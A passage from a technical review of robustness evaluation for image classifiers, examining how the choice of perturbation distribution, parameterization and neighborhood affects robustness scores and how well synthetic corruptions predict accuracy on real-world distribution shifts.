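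A proof could allow for the generator's errors by also covering every image within some distance of a generated one, but that distance would have to be large. In Wong and Kolter's CIFAR-10 experiment, even the closest generated image typically differed from the real corruption by 18 steps per color value, an L2 distance of about 3.9. Voráček's CIFAR-10 experiments with smoothing tested a radius of 0.5.

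A failed proof may produce a counterexample, which a person can inspect to decide whether the classifier or the generator is at fault. A successful proof produces no image to inspect. If a generator can draw only light snow, the proof becomes easier, and an evaluator can't tell from the result that heavy snow is missing. The evaluator can check for such gaps in shear by running a short program on the original digits, but checking for them in snow requires photographs taken in real snow.

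## How strongly does the sampling distribution determine the score?

The perturbation distribution affects a classifier's score through how often its draws cause failures. Two bounds limit how much the score can change when the distribution changes.

### Two bounds

For an image x, let F be the set of parameter values z (such as rotation angles) at which the classifier gives a wrong answer. Under a distribution P, the failure rate is P(F), the probability that a draw falls in F, so PR(x) = 1 − P(F). F depends on the classifier and the image but not on the distribution, so switching from P to Q changes the score by P(F) − Q(F).

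The total variation distance TV(P, Q) is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to any single set. F is one such set, so

| P(F) − Q(F) | ≤ TV(P, Q).

If P and Q have densities p and q, the set whose probability differs most between them is the one where q is greater than p. A classifier that fails on exactly that set reaches the bound, so tightening the bound requires knowing something about the classifier. The bound also holds for the average score over a test set, because an average of differences can't exceed the largest of them.

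The second bound uses the ratio of the densities. Suppose that q(z) is never more than M times p(z). Adding up the density over F gives

Q(F) = ∫_F q(z) dz ≤ ∫_F M p(z) dz = M × P(F).

This bound is much more useful when failures are rare. If 0.1% of draws from P fail and M is 3, at most 0.3% of draws from Q fail. With a total variation distance of 0.4, the first bound would allow 40.1%.

### A classifier that fails beyond 30 degrees

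Suppose a classifier fails exactly when an image is rotated by more than 30 degrees in either direction, and the evaluator allows rotations of up to 35 degrees. If all angles are equally likely, the failure rate is 5/35, or 14.3%.

If the angles instead follow a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 10 degrees, cut off at 35, the failure rate is about 0.22%. This is the difference between the probability that a Gaussian variable is more than 3 standard deviations from its mean (0.270%) and the probability that it is more than 3.5 away (0.047%). Uniform sampling finds 64 times as many failures for the same classifier and neighborhood.

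The total variation distance between these distributions is 0.44, so the gap of 14 percentage points is about a third of the largest possible gap. A classifier that failed beyond 14.3 degrees would produce the largest gap, with a failure rate of 59.0% under the uniform distribution and 15.1% under the Gaussian.

The ratio bound depends on which distribution the evaluator sampled from. The Gaussian density is at most 2.8 times the uniform density, so a measured failure rate of 14.3% under uniform sampling implies a rate of at most 40% under the Gaussian. The uniform density is up to 164 times the Gaussian density, because the Gaussian gives little weight to angles near 35 degrees. A measured rate of 0.22% under the Gaussian therefore implies only that the uniform rate is at most 37%.

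These guarantees are loose because they use only the overall failure rate. An evaluator who records the angle of every draw can do much better by weighting each result by q(z)/p(z) and averaging again. This estimates the score under the new distribution without rerunning the classifier, just as reweighting corruption types gives a new score on a corruption benchmark. Reweighting works best if the original draws cover a wide range of angles. About 143 of 1,000 uniform draws lie beyond 30 degrees, but only about two of 1,000 Gaussian draws do, far too few to estimate how often the classifier fails there.

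### Uniform in which parameter?

Even with a uniform distribution, the score depends on how the evaluator parameterizes the transformation. Suppose a classifier fails when the width of a blur exceeds 1.5 pixels, and the width can be anything from 0 to 3. Sampling the width uniformly gives a failure rate of 50%. Sampling the squared width uniformly, from 0 to 9, gives 75%, since the classifier fails whenever the square is above 2.25.

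PRoA's blur test takes the squared radius as its parameter, so this case is plausible. The total variation distance between the two distributions is 0.25, and this classifier's scores under them differ by exactly that amount.

A logarithmic scale is another reasonable choice, but it needs a lower limit above zero. If the width runs up to 3, lowering that limit from 0.1 to 0.01 cuts the failure rate from 20% to 12%, even though widths between 0.01 and 0.1 are far too small to matter.

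Color transformations have the same problem. In *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts*, Kumar, Goldstein and colleagues (2022) multiply each color channel by 2 to the power θ. If θ for the red channel is uniform between −1 and 1, the factor lies between 0.5 and 2, and half of the draws weaken red. If the factor is uniform over that range instead, only a third do. A report therefore has to name the parameter that is uniform in order to specify the distribution.

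### Random poses and photographed poses

Photographers don't choose their views uniformly. *Strike (with) a Pose* (Alcorn, Li and colleagues, 2018) measured how much this matters for Inception-v3, an ImageNet classifier, using 3D models of 30 kinds of object found in traffic, such as school buses and traffic lights.

One experiment measured classification accuracy on 30 rendered objects under two distributions of poses. The first consisted of 36 views that are common in ImageNet, with the object upright in the center of the picture, at one of three distances, and turned in steps of 30 degrees. Average accuracy was 83.2%. The second drew three rotation angles uniformly from the full circle and the position uniformly from a region in front of the camera. Median accuracy over the 30 objects was 3.09%.

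The first figure may slightly overstate the network's performance, because Alcorn and colleagues picked the 30 models from about 100, partly by how well the network recognized them. But this selection can explain very little of a gap this large.

Odd angles and long distances both lower the score. The random distances span 28 units, while the common views are at 4, 6 and 8 units. If both tests use the same units, at least 71% of the random poses put the object further away than any common view does. Alcorn and colleagues found that correct answers were concentrated at short distances, so the 3.09% partly measures how well the network recognizes objects that appear small.

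"Uniform" is ambiguous here too. Drawing each of the three angles uniformly does not make all orientations equally likely, for the same reason that drawing latitudes uniformly puts too many points near the poles of a globe. The object's roll axis, which normally runs from front to back, is within 30 degrees of vertical in a third of the draws, compared with 13% if all orientations were equally likely.

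The classifier would still perform poorly if all orientations were equally likely. The ratio bound applies to correct answers as well as to failures, and M is π/2 here, so median accuracy would be at most 1.57 × 3.09%, or 4.9%.

A separate distribution for each parameter isn't enough either. The common views include full turns around the vertical axis, and the network recognizes most of them. But when Alcorn and colleagues started from random poses the network had recognized and redrew only this angle, the median failure rate was 69%. Many of those starting poses were tilted or partly upside down. How often a turn causes a failure depends on the tilt, so an evaluator needs to know how often each combination of turn and tilt occurs.

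Suppose a deployed system sees common views 99% of the time and random poses 1% of the time. If we treat the median as an average, its failure rate would be about 18%, compared with 17% for common views alone and 97% for random poses. Reporting only the 97% figure, though accurate for the pose space, would greatly overstate how often this system fails.

Later networks do better, though the tests are not the same. Abbas and Deny (2022) tested 38 networks in *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses* and found that accuracy dropped by an average of 29.5% between upright objects and unusual orientations, and by 14.5% for the best network. Ollikka and Abbas (2024) report in *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* that Google's Gemini 1.5 was highly robust to unusual poses, while the other models they tested were not.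 People also did well unless they saw the image only briefly.

### Distributions that do not overlap

The first bound gives no information about the photographed and random poses. A continuous distribution gives 36 exact views a probability of zero, so the total variation distance is 1 and the bound allows any difference between the scores. The distance can be 1 even when the change is very small, for example when one camera shifts the hue of every image by 10 degrees and another by 11.

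Kumar and colleagues instead use the Wasserstein distance, the average distance the parameter has to move to turn one distribution into the other. For the two cameras, it is 1 degree. A small Wasserstein distance doesn't by itself guarantee similar scores, because a classifier could be right at 10 degrees and wrong at 11. Kumar and colleagues therefore apply a random transformation to every input before the classifier sees it.

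The probability that this randomized classifier is right on an image x equals PR(x) for the original classifier, with the added randomness as the perturbation distribution. For two versions of an image a distance d apart, the probabilities of a right answer differ by at most the total variation distance between their distributions of randomized inputs. If the randomness is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, the total variation distance is at most 2Φ(d/(2σ)) − 1, where Φ is the standard normal distribution function.

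This limit grows more and more slowly as d increases. By Jensen's inequality, the average of the limits over many images is then no higher than the limit at the average distance. If ε is the Wasserstein distance between the two distributions,

change in accuracy ≤ 2Φ(ε/2σ) − 1.

With σ at 10 degrees of hue, switching from one camera to the other can change accuracy by at most 4 points, while a shift averaging 10 degrees could change it by up to 38.

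The bound lets the size of the shift vary from image to image, which suits changes such as lighting. It covers shifts of color balance, hue, and brightness and saturation, but not rotation, because it requires two changes in a row to equal one larger change exactly. The guarantee applies only to the randomized classifier.

### Searching for the least favorable distribution

For cases where an evaluator has no good estimate of the distribution, Wang and colleagues (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) propose non-parametric probabilistic robustness (NPPR), the lowest value that PR(x) can take over a family of allowed distributions. Their experiments estimate NPPR only for pixel noise in L-infinity norm balls, so they don't show how it behaves for rotations or generated images.

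The search uses a small network that reads the classifier's internal features for an image, along with the true label, and outputs a mixture of seven Gaussians. Each draw from the mixture is a coarse pattern, which an up-sampler enlarges to the size of the image. A squashing function then keeps every color value within the allowed radius. Training keeps the classifier fixed and adjusts the small network to lower the true class's score relative to that of the highest-scoring wrong class. Wang and colleagues then draw perturbations for the test images and count how often the classifier is still right.

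These are the results on CIFAR-10 at radius 16/255. All the scores leave out images that the network gets wrong without noise.

| Network | Clean accuracy | Uniform noise | Gaussian noise | Searched distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 87.7% | 97.2% | 95.3% | 76.3% |
| WideResNet50 | 91.1% | 96.3% | 94.2% | 81.3% |
| ResNet50 | 90.8% | 94.9% | 92.4% | 86.8% |
| VGG16 | 92.3% | 93.4% | 89.1% | 74.5% |

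ResNet18 scores 0% under AutoAttack, a standard collection of strong attacks. So the same network in the same neighborhood can score 97%, 95%, 76% or 0%, depending on the distribution. The score is 0% when all the probability is on the input the attacker chooses.

The effect of the search grows with the radius. For ResNet18, the gap between uniform noise and the searched distribution is about 3 points at radius 4/255, 8 points at 8/255 and 21 points at 16/255.

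The ranking of the four networks also changes. ResNet18 falls from first under uniform noise to third under the search, while ResNet50 rises from third to first. Gaussian and Laplace noise give the same order as uniform noise, so an evaluator who tried only these three standard distributions would conclude that the ranking doesn't depend on the distribution.

ResNet18's first place also depends on leaving out the images it misclassifies before any perturbation. If those images count as failures, ResNet18 is last under both distributions, at about 85% under uniform noise and 67% under the search. The only remaining change in order is that ResNet50 overtakes WideResNet50.

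On Tiny ImageNet, a dataset of small photographs in 200 classes, the four networks are within about 1 point of each other under uniform noise, but 11 points apart under the search. Networks with similar scores under uniform noise can therefore differ widely elsewhere in the same ball.

### How far can the search be trusted?

If the family of distributions were unrestricted, the search would be trivial, because whenever a perturbation in the ball fools the classifier, the distribution that always draws it gives a score of zero. Wang and colleagues prove that NPPR would then equal worst-case robustness. Any score above that comes from the limits on the family, so the score now depends on the choice of family as it used to depend on the choice of distribution.

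Their own variations show how much depends on it. All the following scores are for ResNet18 in the same ball.

| What the distribution can depend on | Searched score |
|---|---|
| Image only | 84.2% |
| Image and label (the main result) | 76.3% |
| Neither | 73.3% |
| Label only | 64.9% |
| Label only, without the up-sampler | 36.9% |

The order of these results is wrong in theory. A distribution that can depend on the image can also ignore it, so the lowest score for the first row can't be above the 73.3% in the third. For the same reason, the search behind the main result should have reached 64.9% or less. Wang and colleagues prove a general version of this rule. They also conclude that stronger dependence consistently lowers the score, but the results in their table don't follow that pattern, probably because the more flexible searches stopped well short of the lowest score.

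Results from longer training support this. On a small subset of CIFAR-10, the score with a single Gaussian was 50% after 100 passes through the data, 39% after 300 and 34% after 500. With three Gaussians, the score was 25% after 500 passes. The main results come from 50 passes.

Wang and colleagues call NPPR a conservative estimate, and the searched scores are lower than those for fixed noise. But a search may not find the lowest possible score, so the 76.3% is only an upper limit on that score, and a user can't treat it as a guaranteed minimum.

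The up-sampler allows only patterns that vary smoothly across the image. Without it, the search found more damaging distributions, but training was unstable and the method would not extend easily to larger images. Wang and colleagues therefore left this version out of the main experiments.

ResNet50's first place is also partly due to a weak search. Its score is 86.8% when the search uses ResNet50's own features, but 80.1% when it uses ResNet18's. If the search uses ResNet18's features for all four networks, ResNet50 still comes first, but its lead over ResNet18 shrinks from 10.5 points to 3.9. If it uses ResNet50's features for all four, their scores are within 0.8 points of each other.

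The paper describes the distribution as learned from data, but the data are only images and labels, with no examples of real perturbations. The search finds patterns that raise the classifier's loss, and there is no particular reason to expect a sensor to produce them. The score also doesn't guarantee robustness to changes outside the ball. Motion blur at the mildest level of the corruption benchmark reduces ResNet50's score to 76.5%, compared with its searched score of 86.8%.

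The ratio bound suggests a simpler way to be cautious when there are only one or two parameters. The evaluator can allow every distribution whose density is at most M times the uniform density. The least favorable of these puts as much probability as possible on F, so its failure rate is exactly M × P(F), capped at 100%, and no search is needed to find it. For the classifier that fails beyond 30 degrees, M = 3 gives a failure rate of 43%. The evaluator still has to justify M, but an engineer can discuss a claim like "no angle is more than three times as common as it is under uniform sampling."

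The density-ratio bound doesn't work in a norm ball. For example, uniform noise can brighten or darken each color value, and noise that only brightens them has 2^3072 times the uniform density. The total variation bound is no better, because with so many independent values, even slightly different kinds of noise have a total variation distance close to 1. Yet ResNet18's scores for uniform and Gaussian noise are only 2 points apart. The bounds are loose in high dimensions because they also have to hold for classifiers that are nothing like real ones.

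### Choosing the camera's viewpoint

Few studies directly compare different distributions over the same natural transformation. The clearest comparison concerns camera viewpoints. In *Towards Viewpoint-Invariant Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training*, Ruan, Dong and colleagues (2023) describe a viewpoint by six numbers, three for the camera's rotation and three for its position, each within a fixed range. They built 1,000 synthetic objects from 100 ImageNet classes and trained a neural renderer for each object to draw it from any viewpoint.

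For each object, they search for a mixture of Gaussians over viewpoints that makes

average loss + λ × entropy

as large as possible. Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is. Without this term, the search would collapse onto the single worst viewpoint, just as unrestricted NPPR collapses onto the worst perturbation. The idea comes from an earlier method, *ViewFool*, which used a single Gaussian.

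The failure rates for four ImageNet classifiers were as follows.

| Classifier | Random search | One Gaussian | Five Gaussians |
|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B0 | 79.2% | 95.8% | 95.6% |
| ResNet-50 | 64.1% | 92.1% | 91.6% |
| DeiT-B | 32.3% | 80.6% | 78.9% |
| Swin-B | 19.9% | 74.0% | 70.2% |

The scores change greatly with the sampling distribution, but the order of the classifiers stays the same. This is the opposite of the norm-ball result, though four classifiers in each study are too few to conclude that natural transformations give more stable rankings. Rankings do change between transformations, as in the rotation and blur tests.

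Swin-B has the lowest failure rate in every column and also the biggest increase. If the random column comes from plain random draws, the bounds imply that a rise from 19.9% to 70.2% requires a total variation distance of at least 0.50 between the random and searched distributions. The searched distribution must also make some viewpoints at least 3.5 times as likely as the random one does, which is not an extreme ratio for six parameters. However, Ruan and colleagues don't describe the random baseline in detail. If it kept the worst of several draws, the failure rate for plain draws would be lower and the true gap larger.

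The failures occur across a range of viewpoints. For ResNet-50, going from one Gaussian to five raises the entropy from −10.17 to −0.69 but hardly changes the failure rate. Assuming natural logarithms, this increase in entropy corresponds to a distribution almost five times as wide in each of the six parameters.

*Improving Viewpoint Robustness for Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training* (2023), a longer account of the same method, also tests eight vision-language models such as CLIP. It compares their accuracy on ordinary renderings of the objects from many sides with their accuracy on 100,000 renderings from viewpoints found by a search against a different classifier, a vision transformer. The models rank in the same order on both sets, except that the bottom two swap places. Those two are half a point apart on the ordinary renderings, at 53.4% and 52.9%, but almost 24 points apart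 on the searched ones, where the first falls to 2.5% and the second to 26.2%.

The distribution also affects how much a training method seems to help. Ruan and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on searched viewpoints, the least favorable distribution, and raised its accuracy on such viewpoints from 9.0% to 59.6%. Training on random viewpoints raised the same accuracy to 33.5%. On ObjectNet, a set of real photographs that includes unusual viewpoints and poses, training on searched viewpoints raised accuracy only from 35.9% to 37.4%.

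### Latent neighborhoods

There seems to be no equally direct comparison for latent neighborhoods. The nearest evidence comes from changing the amount of noise. Gaussian noise can in principle move a latent code anywhere, so raising the noise level formally changes only the sampling distribution, not the neighborhood. In *Interpretable but Fragile*, raising the noise level from 0.05 to 0.8 more than tripled the share of bird images on which the standard classifier changed its prediction.

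That is a large effect, but it comes from comparing small steps with big ones. It doesn't show how scores would differ between two distributions whose steps have the same typical length but different directions, such as one that favors changes of lighting and one that favors changes of pose. An evaluator could test this with a single generator by drawing codes from both distributions for the same photographs, matching the amount of visible change, and checking whether the classifiers rank in the same order.

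## Do these neighborhoods match real variation better than uniform or Gaussian noise?

A neighborhood can match real variation in some respects but not others, so "better" covers four claims that an evaluator can test separately.

| Claim | How to test it | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Real changes lie in the neighborhood | Search the neighborhood for a match to a recorded change, as Wong and Kolter do | A snow generator draws only light snow |
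| Sampled images look real | Compare them with photographs | A large norm ball contains every real change, but nearly all its members look like static |
| Labels stay the same | Ask people to name the object | A handwritten 4 becomes a 9 |
| Frequencies match those in use | Compare them with records from deployment | Thick fog is as common as thin fog |

Another, more practical test is whether the classifiers that score well on a neighborhood are the most accurate on real photographs taken under changed conditions. A neighborhood can pass this test even if its images are unrealistic.

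### Comparing altered images with real ones

In *Semantic Perturbations with Normalizing Flows for Improved Generalization*, Yüksel, Stich and colleagues (2021) made one of the few direct comparisons between latent and pixel changes. They encoded CIFAR-10 images with a normalizing flow called Glow, added noise to the codes and decoded the results. They used the Fréchet inception distance (FID) to measure how close the altered images were to CIFAR-10's training images.

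FID compares two collections of images. A pretrained network called Inception turns each image into a list of features. For each collection, the evaluator calculates the mean m of these lists and their covariance matrix C, which records how much the features vary and how they vary together. The distance is

FID = ‖m₁ − m₂‖² + Tr( C₁ + C₂ − 2(C₁C₂)^½ ),

where Tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. If there were only one feature, this would be the squared difference between the two means plus the squared difference between the two standard deviations. A lower FID means that the collections are more alike.

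| How the images were altered | FID | Average L2 change | Average L-infinity change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel attack | 23.61 | 1.13 | 0.03 |
| Random latent noise | 3.71 | 4.18 | 0.41 |
| Latent attack | 3.65 | 4.61 | 0.44 |

Random latent noise moves an image almost four times as far as the pixel attack does, but the resulting images as a group stay much closer to real images than the pixel-attacked ones do. For comparison, images that StyleGAN generates from scratch have an FID of 2.92.

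The pixel changes in these figures came from a ten-step attack, so the figures don't compare latent noise with uniform or Gaussian pixel noise. An attack pushes an image towards the features of a wrong class, which may raise the FID more than random noise of the same size would. But searching for errors can't fully explain the higher FID of the pixel changes, since the latent attack also searches for errors and its FID is as low as that of random latent noise.

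FID also doesn't evaluate any one image's neighborhood. A procedure that returned every photograph unchanged would get a perfect FID. So would one that shuffled the photographs, even though nine in ten of the images returned for a cat would then show other classes, such as trucks and ships.

Yüksel and colleagues' training results are some evidence that the latent changes mostly preserve the image's label. When they trained a ResNet-18 with random latent noise, its accuracy on ordinary test photographs rose from 95.2% to 96.3%. If the noise had often turned cats into dogs, training on those images with the label "cat" would probably have lowered accuracy.

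Their tests also bear on PRBench's suggestion that adversarial training may be enough. Random latent noise lowers the ordinary network's accuracy from 95.2% to 90.5%. The same noise lowers the accuracy of a network trained against pixel attacks from 86.3% to 76.9%, so adversarial training made the network less accurate and less stable on this neighborhood.

### Judging one image at a time

Unlike FID, an automated validator checks each image individually. It typically uses a VAE trained on the same images as the classifier. The VAE reproduces familiar kinds of image well and unfamiliar ones badly. One validator fits a probability distribution to the VAE's errors on the training images and sets a limit that, say, 1% of those images would exceed. It rejects any generated image with an error above that limit.

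*When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* compared two such validators with 220 human judges on images from five test generators. The validators accepted 84% of the images and agreed with the judges 78% of the time. That agreement is modest because most of the images were valid, so a validator that accepted everything would also agree with people fairly often. The validators did worse on detailed images than on simple ones.

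The judges in that study decided whether each image was valid, meaning that a person could confidently give it one of the classifier's labels. A valid image doesn't have to look real, since a digitally altered dog can look strange and still be recognizable as a dog.

Most of the human evidence on generated changes concerns labels, including the approval rates that Christensen and colleagues (90%) and Prabhu and colleagues (95%) found. Maryam and colleagues had two people judge each generated image and counted it as valid or invalid only if both agreed, but all the images had already fooled a classifier.

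No study seems to have shown people random latent changes alongside random pixel noise and asked which looked more like real photographs. Pixel noise at the usual radii would probably preserve labels better than latent changes, since people can hardly see it.

### Does the score predict accuracy on real photographs?

The largest test of prediction is *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, in which Taori, Dave and colleagues compared 204 ImageNet networks under 213 test conditions. They argued that raw accuracy can mislead. Suppose one network scores 80% on ordinary photographs and 75% on photographs from a new source, while another scores 90% and 76%. The second network is more accurate on the new photographs, but its accuracy drops by 14 points, compared with 5 for the first.

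They therefore measured effective robustness,

ρ = (accuracy on the new photographs) − β(accuracy on the ordinary ones),

where β is the accuracy one would expect on the new photographs from a network with that ordinary accuracy. They estimated β from 78 networks with no special training for robustness. A network has positive effective robustness if it does better on the new photographs than its ordinary accuracy predicts.

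The table gives correlations between effective robustness on a synthetic test and on a real one. ImageNetV2 is a set of new photographs collected in the same way as ImageNet's originals. Each example in the video tests is a frame with up to 20 neighboring frames, and the network counts as right only if it labels all of them correctly.

| Synthetic test | ImageNetV2 | ObjectNet | Video frames (ImageNet-Vid) | Video frames (YouTube) |
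|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| Brightness | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.22 | 0.15 |
| Fog | 0.28 | 0.31 | −0.64 | −0.60 |
| Average over corruptions | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.65 | 0.52 |
| Average over norm-ball attacks | −0.04 | −0.19 | 0.84 | 0.70 |

Neither pixel noise nor the more natural-looking changes are consistently better. Brightness changes predict how well networks handle the new photographs better than Gaussian noise does, but they are much worse predictors for the video frames. Fog has a negative correlation with the video tests, so networks that were unusually good in synthetic fog tended to handle small changes between frames unusually badly.

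Neighboring video frames are about the closest thing to a recorded perturbation neighborhood, so the high correlations for norm-ball tests are evidence for pixel perturbations. But the video tests use the worst frame, which favors attacks as a predictor. Averaging over the frames instead would give a probabilistic robustness score for real changes.

Adversarially trained networks probably account for much of the correlation too. On ImageNet-Vid, their accuracy on the worst frame is on average 6.7 points higher than their ordinary accuracy predicts. But the adversarially trained ResNet-50s are still 8.5 points less accurate on the worst frame than an ordinary ResNet-50.

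The correlations for ImageNetV2 may be low partly because effective robustness varies so little there. Ordinary accuracy predicts accuracy on ImageNetV2 almost perfectly, and most networks have an effective robustness within about a point of zero, so chance differences could hide a real relationship. The correlation for brightness also depends on how the corrupted images are stored. It is 0.56 when they are saved to disk but 0.34 when the program creates them in memory, possibly because saving an image compresses it again.

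A correlation doesn't mean that training on the synthetic change will help with real variation. One network trained on saturation changes lost 1% of its accuracy under such changes, compared with 12% for an ordinary network, but it lost 18% on video frames, compared with 19% for the ordinary network.

### A dispute about synthetic tests

In *The Many Faces of Robustness*, Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020) disputed the conclusion that robustness to synthetic changes rarely carries over to real data. They collected 1,000 blurry photographs from Flickr and found that every method that helped on ImageNet-C also helped on them. They also collected ImageNet-R, a set of 30,000 paintings, toys, embroideries and other renditions of ImageNet objects. Training a ResNet-50 with two kinds of augmentation, AugMix and DeepAugment, cut its error on ImageNet-R from 63.9% to 53.2% but hardly changed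 its error on ordinary photographs of the same classes.

The same kinds of training helped very little when the location changed. A ResNet-50 trained to identify types of business from North American storefronts had an error of 27.2% on similar storefronts and 56.7% on French ones. The best augmentation method reduced the error on French storefronts only to 55.4%. French buildings differ in architecture and design, which blur and noise do not imitate.

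The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Taori and colleagues added ImageNet-R to their own tests and found that robustness on it had a correlation of only 0.35 with robustness to synthetic corruptions. But the correlation was 0.76 among networks trained for robustness by methods other than adversarial training. Robustness to synthetic corruptions seems to predict robustness to real changes that affect an image in a similar way, mainly by altering its texture and fine detail.

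### Which corruptions predict best?

Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021), in *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, looked for the mixture of corruptions that best predicts accuracy losses on five real test sets. They started with 40 corruptions and counted two as overlapping if training on either one made a network more robust to the other. They then grouped the corruptions by overlap into six categories, including blurs, spatial changes, lighting changes and color distortions. Across 21 networks, accuracy losses from two corruptions in the same category had an average correlation of 0.67, versus 0.10 for corruptions in different categories.

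They then built thousands of small benchmarks at random. Benchmarks with six corruptions had an average correlation with the real test sets of 0.67 when the corruptions came from only two categories, and 0.72 when there was one from each of the six categories. Benchmarks with twelve corruptions averaged 0.74 when the categories were equally represented and 0.68 when they were very unequal. The best design, with three corruptions from each category, reached 0.75. ImageNet-C and a related older benchmark both averaged between 0.65 and 0.70.

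An evaluator with no particular deployment in mind should weight different kinds of change equally. ImageNet-C instead gives more weight to noise and blur. The improvement from equal weighting is fairly small, though, and the older benchmarks predicted losses on ImageNetV2 better.

These correlations are much higher than Taori and colleagues' figures, mostly because the two teams measured different things. Laugros and colleagues used the raw drop in accuracy, which is appropriate only if the networks have about the same ordinary accuracy. They say this holds in all their experiments, but their collection includes an adversarially trained ResNet-50 and a large network pretrained on Instagram images. Taori and colleagues list ordinary accuracies of 62.4% and 84.2% for two networks of these kinds. Some of the correlation may therefore come from differences in general accuracy, which an evaluator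 could measure without corrupting any images.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

Most of those networks are now old. In *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) tested newer networks, including Mask2Former and InternImage, on labeling every pixel of a street scene. All had been trained on Cityscapes, a set of city street photographs. The researchers applied ImageNet-C's 15 corruptions to Cityscapes images at severity 3 and compared the networks' performance on these images with their performance on ACDC, which contains photographs of similar streets at night and in fog, rain and snow.

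| Synthetic test | Real test | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 15 corruptions | All ACDC conditions | 0.759 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

How realistic a synthetic corruption looks evidently doesn't determine how well it predicts performance in real conditions. Synthetic snow predicts performance in real snow well, even though the two look quite different to a person. Synthetic frost, which is just a picture of frost laid over the image, predicts performance in real fog much better than synthetic fog does.

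The squared correlation, which is the share of the variation between networks in one test that the other accounts for, is 75% for snow, 12% for fog and 7% for brightness and night. Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that synthetic corruptions are generally a reliable proxy, but not for every condition. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) reports the same pattern but treats even the weak positive correlations as a reason to avoid the effort of collecting real images. For fog and night, the weak correlations are instead a good reason to collect real images.

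These correlations don't adjust for accuracy in clear weather, so they will be higher if some networks are better than others in all conditions. They also measure how networks compare rather than how often they fail. If every network lost 5 points of accuracy in synthetic snow and 30 in real snow, the correlation could be perfect even though the synthetic score would greatly underestimate the failure rate in real snow.

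Synthetic and natural tests can still rank vision transformers differently. *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?* (August 2026) makes a small comparison of networks fine-tuned after pretraining, networks distilled from another network (trained to imitate it) and networks trained from scratch. On ImageNet-C, the fine-tuned network scores 75.5%, the one trained from scratch 72.2% and three distilled ones about 71%. The paper finds a different order on natural shifts. Only one fine-tuned network and one trained from scratch were tested on ImageNet-C, so the disagreement needs confirming with more networks.

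Recent work on vision-language models mostly measures robustness to synthetic and natural changes separately. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026) finds that CLIP does much worse on naturally difficult images, while SigLIP 2 holds up better in nearly every test. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) summarizes several studies of corruptions. One tested models on seven benchmarks with 14 corruptions and found only a weak correlation between accuracy and robustness, which suggests that a corruption test adds information beyond clean accuracy. Another tested 84 CLIP models and found that sensitivity to blur depends strongly on the image encoder's design. None of these studies shows whether a model's score under synthetic blur predicts its accuracy on blurry photographs.

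There is even less evidence that generated neighborhoods match real variation. Dünkel and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on an equal mixture of ImageNet photographs and their own generated images. Its accuracy on a real shifted dataset improved without a significant loss on ImageNet, so the generated changes must have something in common with real ones. But images that are useful for training don't necessarily make an accurate test. To find out, researchers would have to score many classifiers on both the generated images and matching real photographs, as Agnihotri and colleagues did for corruptions.

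### Where pixel noise is the right choice

Pixel noise closely resembles one real effect, the noise from a camera's sensor. An engineer can measure sensor noise by photographing a still scene a hundred times and calculating how much each color value varies. The measurements give the frequency of each amount of noise as well as the range, which is more information than most generators provide. Gaussian noise with the same strength everywhere is only a first approximation, because sensor noise depends on brightness and cameras process images in ways that spread it between neighboring pixels. An engineer can use the same photographs to improve the approximation.

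Pixel noise has practical advantages too. It needs no generator, so reconstruction errors can't affect the score. Its radius has a fixed meaning, unlike a latent distance. At small radii the label almost never changes, so evaluators don't need human reviewers or filters to check it.

Gaussian noise also gives some information about adversarial examples, as Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, showed. Suppose the boundary between right and wrong answers is flat and lies at an L2 distance d from the image. Noise causes an error when its component towards the boundary is greater than d. That component has a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, so the error rate μ is Φ(−d/σ), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. Solving for d gives

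d = −σ × Φ⁻¹(μ).

A 1% error rate under noise with σ = 0.1 implies that the nearest error is 0.23 away. On a CIFAR-10 image, that noise has a typical length of 5.54, more than 20 times the distance to the nearest error.

Real boundaries aren't flat, but Ford and colleagues found that this formula was approximately right for most test images in several CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks. In one ImageNet example, 0.1% of noisy copies at σ = 0.08 received a particular wrong label. The formula predicts that the nearest image with that label is at a distance of 0.246, and an attack found one at 0.189. When the attack could aim for any wrong label, it found an error only 0.024 away, so the formula can badly overestimate the distance.

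A related theorem holds for every classifier. If at least a share μ of the noisy copies are errors, the median distance from a noisy copy to the nearest error is at most −σ × Φ⁻¹(μ). This bound does not apply to the distance from the original image.

This connection helps explain why Gaussian noise and norm-ball attacks have such similar correlations in Taori and colleagues' results. Both depend on how far away the nearest errors are in pixel space.

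### Taking frequencies from actual use

Even a generator that draws perfect fog gives a misleading score if it draws thick fog too often. Zhao describes a way to include frequencies. A classifier's overall reliability is the average of PR(x) over the inputs it receives in use. To estimate it, an evaluator can divide the inputs into groups, use data to estimate how often each group occurs, and add up

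P(group) × (average PR in the group).

The group probabilities are the operational profile. Zhao also points out that the measure of failure has to suit the system. A shutdown system that acts only on request needs a probability of failure per request, while a system that runs continuously needs a failure rate per hour. A car's camera takes many pictures of the same sign, and errors on those pictures tend to occur together, so a failure rate per picture doesn't directly give a rate per journey.

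To use an operational profile, an evaluator needs to express the perturbation in units that somebody records. This is possible for fog because weather stations report visibility, the distance at which 5% of a beam's light remains. In the fog formula that Kar and colleagues use, a share e^(−βd) of the light remains at distance d, so β is about 3 divided by the visibility, or 0.015 per meter when visibility is 200 meters. Nobody has a conversion like this for a snow slider or a latent code, so the evaluator would have to match generated images with photographs from the deployed camera.

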